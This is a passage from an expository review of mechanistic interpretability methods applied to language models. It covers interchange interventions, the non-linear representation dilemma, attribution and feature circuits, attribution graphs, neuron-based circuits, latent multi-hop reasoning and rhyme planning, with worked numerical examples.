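DAS has an advantage over SAE features because it learns its directions for the variable under test, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without reference to it. This difference can't explain why SAE features did worse than single entries, because in both cases the method learned only which items to swap. So on these tasks, rewriting the activation as interpretable features made the variables slightly harder to isolate.

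The ranking is less consistent in Gemma 2 2B. Every method averaged about 30% for the carry, and the SAE reached 44% at its best layer, compared with 35% for DAS. None of these methods found a good match for the causal model, which may mean that Gemma doesn't add numbers by carrying.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, from late 2026, reports that its new method scored below DAS on all six combinations of model and city attribute, though above the other published methods on five of them. On the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small, the new method scored 80.1% and DAS 79.0%. Swapping the entire outputs of the same attention heads scored 77.2%, so nearly all of the success came from knowing which heads to use rather than from finding a subspace within them. A random subspace scored 40.5%.

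The last two rows of the table come from the only team that entered this part of the competition. Adding a non-linear step raised the city scores by 8 to 12 points. But Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might find variables that aren't in the model, and call for more controls.

### Can a flexible map match any network to any algorithm?

That warning comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS uses a rotation to match a network's activations to the variables of a causal model, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

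- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own state, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the exact input from that state. The map can then act as a lookup table, turning each swapped combination into a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. This can work even if the network never computed the algorithm's intermediate variables.

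Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. One experiment used the name task, with an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was whether the giver was named first or second. With a non-linear map, the IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models, which had learned nothing. The largest model they used, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Linear maps scored nearly 100% only in the fully trained model.

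On the task of comparing two pairs, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer of a small network than in the other layers. Non-linear maps removed this difference, so a researcher using them would lose the evidence about where the network holds the variable in a usable form.

#### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, since later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. The proof then no longer applies, and the Pythia results support the restriction, because the linear scores followed the model's ability much more closely. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the restriction formally. Some linear scores also exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. And if a network does encode a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it.

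Even a rotation can fit more than one algorithm. Suppose the adding network has a layer that only stores the three inputs, h = (a, b, c), and a later layer adds them. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns the target state (1, 2, 3) into (3.5, 4.5, 3), and the output is 11, as predicted if the layer computes a + b. Swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 3, 4) and an output of 8, as predicted if it computes b + c. Both hypotheses would score 100% on every set of pairs, although this layer computes neither sum. The first swap also produces fractions, which never occur in this layer when the inputs are whole numbers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

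#### Asking for predictions on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that causal abstraction is still useful. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. They count a match under an arbitrary map as an implementation in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use it to control the network. But such a match may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the map, and there is no reason to expect a map that works like a lookup table to do that.

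The disagreement is therefore partly about the test's purpose. Any map that works is enough for controlling a network on a fixed set of inputs, but learning what the network itself computes requires a match that holds beyond those inputs. Geiger and colleagues point to work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. They leave open which maps are suitable and expect the answer to vary between kinds of systems and tasks.

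Sutter and colleagues' results show that the choice of test inputs matters. Their maps did well on new sentences containing names seen in training, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. When the training and test sets had no names in common, IIA fell to a low level.

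## Which of a model's active features influence its answer?

An interchange intervention starts from a guess about which activations hold a variable. Without one, a researcher using an SAE has to search through its features. A few hundred features are active on each token of a prompt, and most barely affect the answer. Ablating them one at a time would find the important ones, but a 15-token prompt with 250 active features per token would take 3,750 runs of the model.

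### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Attribution makes the search cheaper by estimating what each ablation would do. Templeton and colleagues start from a logit difference L, the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a plausible wrong one. They then compute the gradient g of L with respect to the activation x. This is a list as long as x, and each entry gives the rate at which L rises when the matching entry of x increases slightly. For a feature with activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ,

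attributionᵢ = fᵢ · (dᵢ · g)

The dot product dᵢ · g is the rate at which L rises as the state moves along the feature's direction, and the activation fᵢ is how far the feature has moved it. If fᵢ is 5 and dᵢ · g is 0.2, the attribution is their product, 1, so removing the feature should lower L by about 1. One backward pass gives g at every token position, and therefore the attribution of every active feature.

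The true effect of an ablation is

ablation effectᵢ = L(x) − L(x − fᵢdᵢ)

The two agree if L changes at a constant rate while the feature's activation falls to zero. In a real model the rate often varies, and attribution uses only the rate at the starting point. Three invented cases, all with the feature's activation f at 5, show what can go wrong:

| How L depends on f | Rate at f = 5 | Attribution | Ablation effect |
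|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2·f | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| min(f, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| max(0, f − 4) | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In the second row, the later layers respond to changes in the feature only up to a value of 3. A small reduction from 5 makes no difference, so attribution misses a feature that matters a lot. In the third row, they respond only to changes above 4, so attribution makes the feature look five times as important as it is.

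A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the rate over several values between zero and f. In the second row, the rate is 1 up to a value of 3 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.6, and 0.6 × 5 gives the correct effect of 3. But each extra value needs another backward pass. Even a perfect estimate would share ablation's weaknesses, such as the possibility that backup components hide a feature's role.

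### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

Templeton and colleagues tried attribution on Claude 3 Sonnet with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento, the capital of California. They used Albany, the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals, as the wrong answer.

To check the estimates, they ablated every active feature at every position. The five features with the largest ablation effects had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These were also the top five by attribution, in a slightly different order.

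Activation strength would have been a poor way to find these features. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, the California feature the 97th, and the Los Angeles feature the 162nd. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. Across all active features in the case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8.

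The most active features tend to describe the words in a prompt more than what the model infers from them, as a shorter prompt shows. After "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the model favours "sad" over "happy". Of the two features with the largest effects on that preference, one responded to people wanting to be alone and the other to expressions of sadness. Apart from features that respond to the start of any text, the most active ones included a feature for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

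The California and Los Angeles features might have mattered only because they are related to Bryant. To test this, Templeton and colleagues also asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the answer is the Boston Celtics). The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalry, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as one would expect if the model uses them to find the state.

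This is better evidence of ordinary use than clamping the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, because the researchers only removed features that were already active, and the effects changed with the question. But they describe the example as "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used other wrong answers as the baseline, attribution and ablation sometimes picked out features broadly related to trivia or geography. The researchers suspect that these features lead the model to name a city rather than continue with something uninformative.

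A feature's attribution depends on which wrong answer is the baseline for the logit difference. A feature that raises the scores of all capitals by 2 doesn't change the difference between Sacramento and Albany, so its attribution is zero. Against a wrong answer that isn't a city, its attribution would be 2. Both results are right, but the first is about why the model chose Sacramento over Albany, and the second is partly about why it named a city.

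On some other prompts, the method found only features close to the input words or the output word. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the intermediate steps happened before or after the middle layer, so their SAE could not detect them.

### Linking features into circuits

To follow a computation through a model, researchers need dictionaries at many layers and a way to measure how features affect one another. With these they can build a feature circuit, which *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes as a graph that runs from the input through causally relevant features to the token scores. A feature's weight is how much the output would change if its activation were zero, and a link's weight is the direct effect of one feature on another.

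In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimated these effects with gradients, which let them find circuits for thousands of behaviours automatically. They also developed a practical test of whether people can use a circuit's labels. Suppose a classifier has to tell doctors from nurses by their biographies, and every doctor in its training data is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier can score 100% on this data by detecting only gender, but it would then score 50% on new data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

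The usual correction is to collect examples that separate gender from profession. In SHIFT, a method developed by Marks and colleagues, a person instead reads the labels of the features in the classifier's circuit and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of such features. Marks and colleagues found that the classifier generalised better after these features were removed.

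Here the labels were a useful guide to the features' effects, unlike in many of the steering experiments. This is probably because the circuit had already excluded features with little influence, so the labels only had to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The better accuracy shows that removing the whole group helped, but some of the labels in it could still be wrong.

Marks and colleagues also score how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour. Let m(model) be the average logit difference in the full model, m(circuit) the value when only the circuit is intact, m(rest) the value when only the circuit is missing, and m(none) the value with everything ablated. Then

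faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Suppose the four values are 4.5, 4.1, 0.7 and 0.5, in that order. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Despite its name, completeness is best when it is close to zero. It helps detect redundancy, because a circuit that leaves out a duplicate mechanism can be highly faithful, but its completeness will be far from zero.

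### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace features through a whole model for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

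Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of fairly hard prompts, where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. Small errors also build up from layer to layer.

For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features don't reconstruct. They also keep the attention patterns (how much each token position draws on the others) and the divisors in the rescaling steps the same as in the original run. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on that prompt.

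Freezing these parts also makes the links simple to calculate. If a source feature has activation a and its link to a target feature has strength w, it contributes a·w to the target's input, which is the sum of the contributions from all its sources. For example, a source with activation 4 and link strength 0.5 contributes 2, and another with activation 3 and link strength −0.2 contributes −0.6. Together they give the target an input of 1.4, and the target activates if that is above its threshold.

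A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it to the nodes and links that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and a person then groups those with similar labels.

A graph can't show where an error node's contribution came from, because no links lead into error nodes. It also can't show why attention moved information from one word to another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph traced the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", while "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acted mainly on the attention patterns.

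### What the interventions can confirm

The local replacement model gives the same output as the original model by construction, so matching outputs aren't evidence that the graph is correct. The two models might reach the same answer in different ways and respond differently to a change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. For instance, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing a group of "Texas" features should change the answer to another state's capital.

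Some of the agreement between the graph's predictions and the results of these tests is guaranteed. To intervene, the researchers choose a layer and hold the activations before it at altered values, which keeps indirect effects from building up there. Features before that layer can therefore change only by the direct effects already in the graph. If the graph predicts that one of them will fall by 40%, it will, whether or not the model normally works that way.

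Features after the chosen layer can test the graph, because the original model computes them. A direct effect in the graph may be too weak to notice beside mechanisms missing from the graph. An indirect effect, which passes through several features, may not exist in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of such interventions generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

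Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output, which are easy to interpret and aren't guaranteed by the way the intervention works. These effects still don't prove that the model ordinarily uses a feature, because the researchers often clamp features at a negative multiple of their normal value, which has the same problem as the negative clamp on the code error feature.

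Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, including one in which the model plans a rhyme ahead of time, come from those successes. Even in these cases, the attribution graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The experiments are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but they don't show how common those mechanisms are.

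### Editing an antonym in three languages

An experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the parts of a task separately. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs suggested that it combines separate features for the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (smallness) and the language of the answer.

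They edited each part separately, suppressing one group of features and activating a replacement taken from another prompt:

- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a word similar to "small" in the language of the prompt.
- Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made it answer with the word for "cold" in that language.
- Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

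This is stronger evidence than a single changed answer. The same edit also worked in French and Chinese, where it should have failed if the features for opposites were specific to English. The rest of the task stayed intact, which would be hard to explain if the edit had merely disrupted the model.

However, the researchers had to use strengths of up to six times the features' natural activation. Such edits call for caution because a direction can have one effect at its natural strength and an unrelated effect at six times that strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

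Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards a third. This matters for swaps because they change two groups of features at once. Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, whereas Lindsey and colleagues chose their features from graphs and got results that fitted the labels. It seems unlikely that this happened by coincidence in all three languages. But the experiment doesn't establish that the features have the same effects at normal strength.

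### Are neurons better units than dictionary features?

Researchers could avoid error nodes by building circuits from the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary's features. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Most researchers had rejected neurons as units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A neuron's activation is also rarely exactly zero, as Hanna and colleagues note, so it is hard to say when the neuron is active.

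Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because they used the output of an MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, an attribution method that treats the non-linear steps as linear and needs only one backward pass.

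The comparison of methods used subject-verb agreement, for example whether "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" or "do". In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which makes it about as compact as circuits made of SAE features.

Editing neurons can also change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues used 50 questions that ask for a state's capital but name only another city in the state. On most of them, varying one neuron between zero and twice its normal activation was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state. This edit is much smaller than the strongest antonym edits, though the model is different and the effect is simpler.

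#### How many jobs a neuron has

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the original evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Roughly 90% of these units had one main job, and about 7% had two related ones. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

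In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model to zero on every run, except those of neurons in a block that is always on. The prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's weak activity therefore seems to matter little, which partly answers the objection about neurons that are never quite off.

Many neurons may still be involved despite this result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its error from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many per token. A researcher tracing its whole computation therefore has more to explain.

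#### Editing with neurons

A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs may have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. The neuron's automatic label does not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

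In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both the texts that activate them and their effects on the output. They found that these neurons steered open models about as well as methods that need training. The neurons were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

So the 2026 evidence supports treating neurons as a serious alternative for edits, but it doesn't show that they are clearly better units. Neurons require no dictionary and leave no reconstruction error, which makes it easier to tell whether a result comes from the model or from the tool. Their main disadvantage is that so many of them can be involved in a single answer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.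 Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons for a single question about a capital, then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They consider a reasonably complete circuit still too large for a person to interpret easily without better ways to group and describe its neurons.

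## Do language models use intermediate facts when they reason in several steps?

The antonym edits changed things that the prompt mentioned directly. Other tasks seem to require a fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may do the same, or it may have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin because many texts mention both cities. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) calls such links shortcuts. They let a model answer correctly without combining the two facts.

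### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced an attribution graph for the prompt and grouped its features. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. Both pathways raise the score of "Austin".

They then inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model by clamping the features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

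These results show that the model handles the place and the request for a capital separately, but they don't rule out a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. Inhibiting the Dallas features should remove "Austin" whether the model uses that shortcut or goes through Texas. The Texas features could also weaken even if they had no effect on the answer. To distinguish the two hypotheses, a researcher has to change the Texas features while leaving the Dallas features unchanged.

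To swap features between prompts, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Activating features for Georgia instead produced "Atlanta", those for British Columbia "Victoria", those for China "Beijing" and those for the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople". The swaps that needed stronger injection all involved places that are not US states. The researchers suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into the mechanism active on a prompt about a state.

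"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concludes that the model reasons in two steps. It concludes that the model also has a shortcut, because the graph contains a direct link from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin". An invented example shows how a swap can succeed despite a shortcut. Suppose a capital's score is the sum of what the state features and the shortcut contribute. In model A, Texas contributes 6 to Austin's score and the shortcut contributes 3. In model B, Texas contributes 3 and the shortcut contributes 6.

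| Intervention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin 9 | Austin 9 |
| Remove Texas | Austin 3 | Austin 6 |
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento 6, Austin 3 | Austin 6, Sacramento 3 |
| The same, with California at triple strength | Sacramento 18, Austin 3 | Sacramento 9, Austin 6 |

The swap works in model A at normal strength, although a third of Austin's score came from the shortcut. In model B, the shortcut normally contributes most of the score, but a strong enough injection still produces "Sacramento". So a swap that works only at unusual strength is poor evidence about which route normally contributes more.

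### An addition hidden in a citation

Lindsey and colleagues also tested an intermediate step in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one active feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The feature is also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. That year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

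Replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit is the one expected, since 9 + 9 = 18. If the model had only memorised the date of this citation, there would be no reason to expect 1998. Suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the output, but it weakened later features for the sum enough to change the prediction.

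Sometimes the result of an addition is only an intermediate step, as in "(4 + 5) * 3". In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 promoted "9" by default, but they also activated a pathway leading to "27" because other features indicated that a multiplication followed.

### Swaps across many prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) tried to change Gemma 2 2B's answer from one US state's capital to another's, for all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. The model gave the intended capital in 72.8% of these swaps. When the target was Austin, 40 of 49 swaps worked. Random features, matched in number and layer, never worked, and features chosen only for their influence in the graph worked at most 6 times.

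The 72.8% success rate includes swaps of more than the state. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried swapping the features for the city, the state and the capital, separately and in every combination, and searched for a better strength when the default failed. They counted the pair as a success if any of the seven versions worked. Some successes may therefore not involve a second step, because turning up the features for "Sacramento" may be enough to produce "Sacramento". Success also varied by subject. It was 77.8% for naming the author of a book from one of its characters, 41.7% for the founder of the company behind a product, and 18.9% for a painter's first name.

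Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The influential neurons fell into groups like those in Claude, and changing any group except the one for the word "state" changed the top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers picked one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, so some of these changes may also have gone well beyond natural values.

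Models that take images as input give similar results. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used 40 questions about pictures of flags, such as which administrative division contains the capital of the flag's country. Changing the model's representation of the country alone could redirect the final answer, and changing its representation of the capital as well gave better control.

### How often do models take two steps?

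The first systematic studies predate these feature swaps. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is the bridge entity, the unstated link between the two facts. Researchers call each of the two steps a hop.

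To test the first hop, Yang and colleagues changed the song title in a prompt from, for example, "Thriller" to "Superstition". They then used the logit lens to check whether the model's activations favoured "Stevie Wonder" more than before. Depending on the layer, this happened in up to 71% of cases in the smallest model and up to 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test the second hop, they nudged an activation x in the direction that most increases this recall score:

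new x = x + α·(gradient of the recall score)

They then checked whether the model's next-token probabilities moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This tests whether the model responds similarly to the two prompts, not whether it answers correctly. The probabilities moved closer in up to 64% of cases in the smallest model, and the share was no higher in larger models.

Both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. If the two results were independent, both tests would succeed on about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of prompts, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. The test of the second hop also considers only the direction of the effect for a very small α, so a negligible improvement counts as much as one that would change the answer. But success rates varied widely between types of prompt. For questions about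 the national anthem of a country identified by its president, both tests succeeded at least 66% of the time in every model.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, did more to exclude shortcuts. They wrote 82,020 queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and for each model removed the queries that the model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, if a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it may not need to identify John Lennon. More than 70,000 queries remained for each of the six models. They sampled from these to compare queries that a model answered correctly with queries it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

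To look for the bridge entity, the researchers copied the activation at the end of "Imagine" into another prompt that led the model to describe the entity it encoded. The description named the bridge entity for 46% to 75% of correctly answered queries, depending on the model, and for 41% to 78% of incorrectly answered ones, so models often had the right intermediate fact and still gave a wrong answer.

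Biran and colleagues suspected that the bridge entity sometimes emerges too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second hop. They tested this with back-patching, which inserts an activation saved from a later layer into an earlier layer while the model processes the same prompt again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the model's wrong answers, depending on the model and the token position.

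In these rates, a query counts as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39% of failures would appear repaired. The successes were concentrated in particular layers, which suggests that luck doesn't explain all of them, but the study reports no rate for a pair of layers chosen in advance. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes the broader idea that models resolve the hops in layer order.

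### When the fact is there but the swap fails

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that one model can solve similar-looking tasks in different ways. A small Llama 3 model was given ten examples of a task and then a new case. When the model had to give the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the logit lens usually found the English opposite in the middle layers. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens found no sign of the director, even when the model answered correctly. A second decoding method gave broadly similar results.

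They then tested whether the decoded intermediate affects the answer. Suppose the model is translating the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish, so the answer is "auténtico". The researchers insert an activation from a run that translates the opposite of "philosophical" into German. If the activation supplies only the intermediate word "practical", the model should answer with the Spanish for "practical".

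On average, the patch lowered the measure for the old answer by 0.95 but raised it for the predicted new answer by only 0.20. The measure for the German answer rose by 0.24, so the activation probably also carried the other task or its finished answer. If Khandelwal and Pavlick had checked only whether the answer changed, the intermediate would have looked far more influential. However, they inserted every activation at one typical layer and relative position, and choosing these separately for each prompt might have worked more often.

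The effect of swapping an activation can depend on when the swap is made. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal states instead of written words. On an artificial three-step task, replacing the activation at the start of the series with one from a run with a different intermediate value produced the predicted answer in 90.1% of cases. By the fifth internal step, the rate was 0.5%. A researcher who tested only the later steps could have wrongly concluded that the intermediate value didn't matter.

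A swap may also fail because the model represents the same entity differently in different contexts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced the bridge entity's representation with the same entity's representation from another fact. Its results suggest that models get better at two-hop questions as their representations of the same entity become more alike across facts.

### Facts that a model can state but not build on

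*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studied models that had learned a new fact through further training, such as a person's new citizenship of Japan. The models stated the new fact correctly 97% to 100% of the time. But models trained with ordinary methods correctly answered only about 30% of 213 questions that required a second hop, such as who is head of state of the person's country. Many of their wrong answers named the new country itself. The original models correctly answered 51% to 55% of the equivalent questions about the old facts.

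Shi compared the activation at the end of "the country she is a citizen of" with the original model's activations for the person's old and new countries. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activation at a late layer was closer to the new country on 23% of questions before ordinary training and 38% after it. Shi then replaced this activation at one layer with the original model's activation for the new country, taken from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%, whereas inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%. The second step, from the country to the answer, therefore still worked but was receiving the wrong country.

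Shi also trained models to make the activation match the new country, which raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. In models trained this way, putting the old country back lowered accuracy on the fill-in version from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. Supplying the right country and removing it both changed accuracy, so the second hop depended on this activation. Because the inserted activations came from ordinary sentences and needed no amplification, this result is stronger evidence about normal computation than a swap at several times the natural strength.

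### Showing that the model normally takes the step

A successful swap shows that the later layers can read the intermediate value at that place and in that form. To show that they normally do, we also need evidence about what happens when nobody supplies a new value. One test is to remove the intermediate fact, without pushing its features below zero, and measure how much the answer's score falls. In the invented example, removing Texas would lower Austin's score by two thirds in model A and by one third in model B, although "Austin" would remain the top answer in both.

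Researchers can also swap values without amplifying them. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds a direction for each word that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. To exchange two concepts, the researchers measure how far an activation lies along each direction, switch the two values and leave the rest unchanged. When they suppressed this whole family of representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning, which suggests that it normally relies on some of them. That result doesn't identify which intermediate fact a particular answer depends on.

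For longer chains, the test has to separate the steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) compares runs in which one intermediate entity differs and the others stay the same. If changing the second entity affects the answer only at certain layers, and changing the third affects it only at later ones, the model is probably working through the chain in order, since a shortcut from the first entity to the answer would not produce that pattern.

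## Do language models use a planned word before they write it?

A model that plans a word must hold it while writing the words that lead up to it, so the planned word has to affect several words, whereas the intermediate fact in a two-step question only has to affect the next one. Researchers usually test for planning with rhyming couplets. The end of the first line fixes the sound that should end the second, and the words in between have to make sense.

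Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet. It could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could plan, choosing a candidate ending before it starts the line and then writing words that lead to it. If the model plans, it should already represent the candidate ending at the line break, the token that separates the two lines. Changing that representation should then change both the last word and the words before it in the second line.

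### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced an attribution graph back from "rabbit" and found an important group of features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected to find improvisation. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and these candidate features later raised the score of "rabbit".

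To find out where these features matter, the researchers suppressed both and added a "green" feature from another poem, testing one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activated comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

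The researchers then injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" as the model completed 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but makes sense. In another poem, injecting the "rabbit" feature produced a line about "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

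The 70% figure doesn't show how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their dictionary lacked the right features for the rest, or the model sometimes improvises.

### Carrying a rhyme forward without planning

A model could hold rhyme information at the line break without having planned anything, because the word just before the break already determines the rhyme. Attention may copy information about that word's sound to the next position, where a probe could read it even if no later computation used it.

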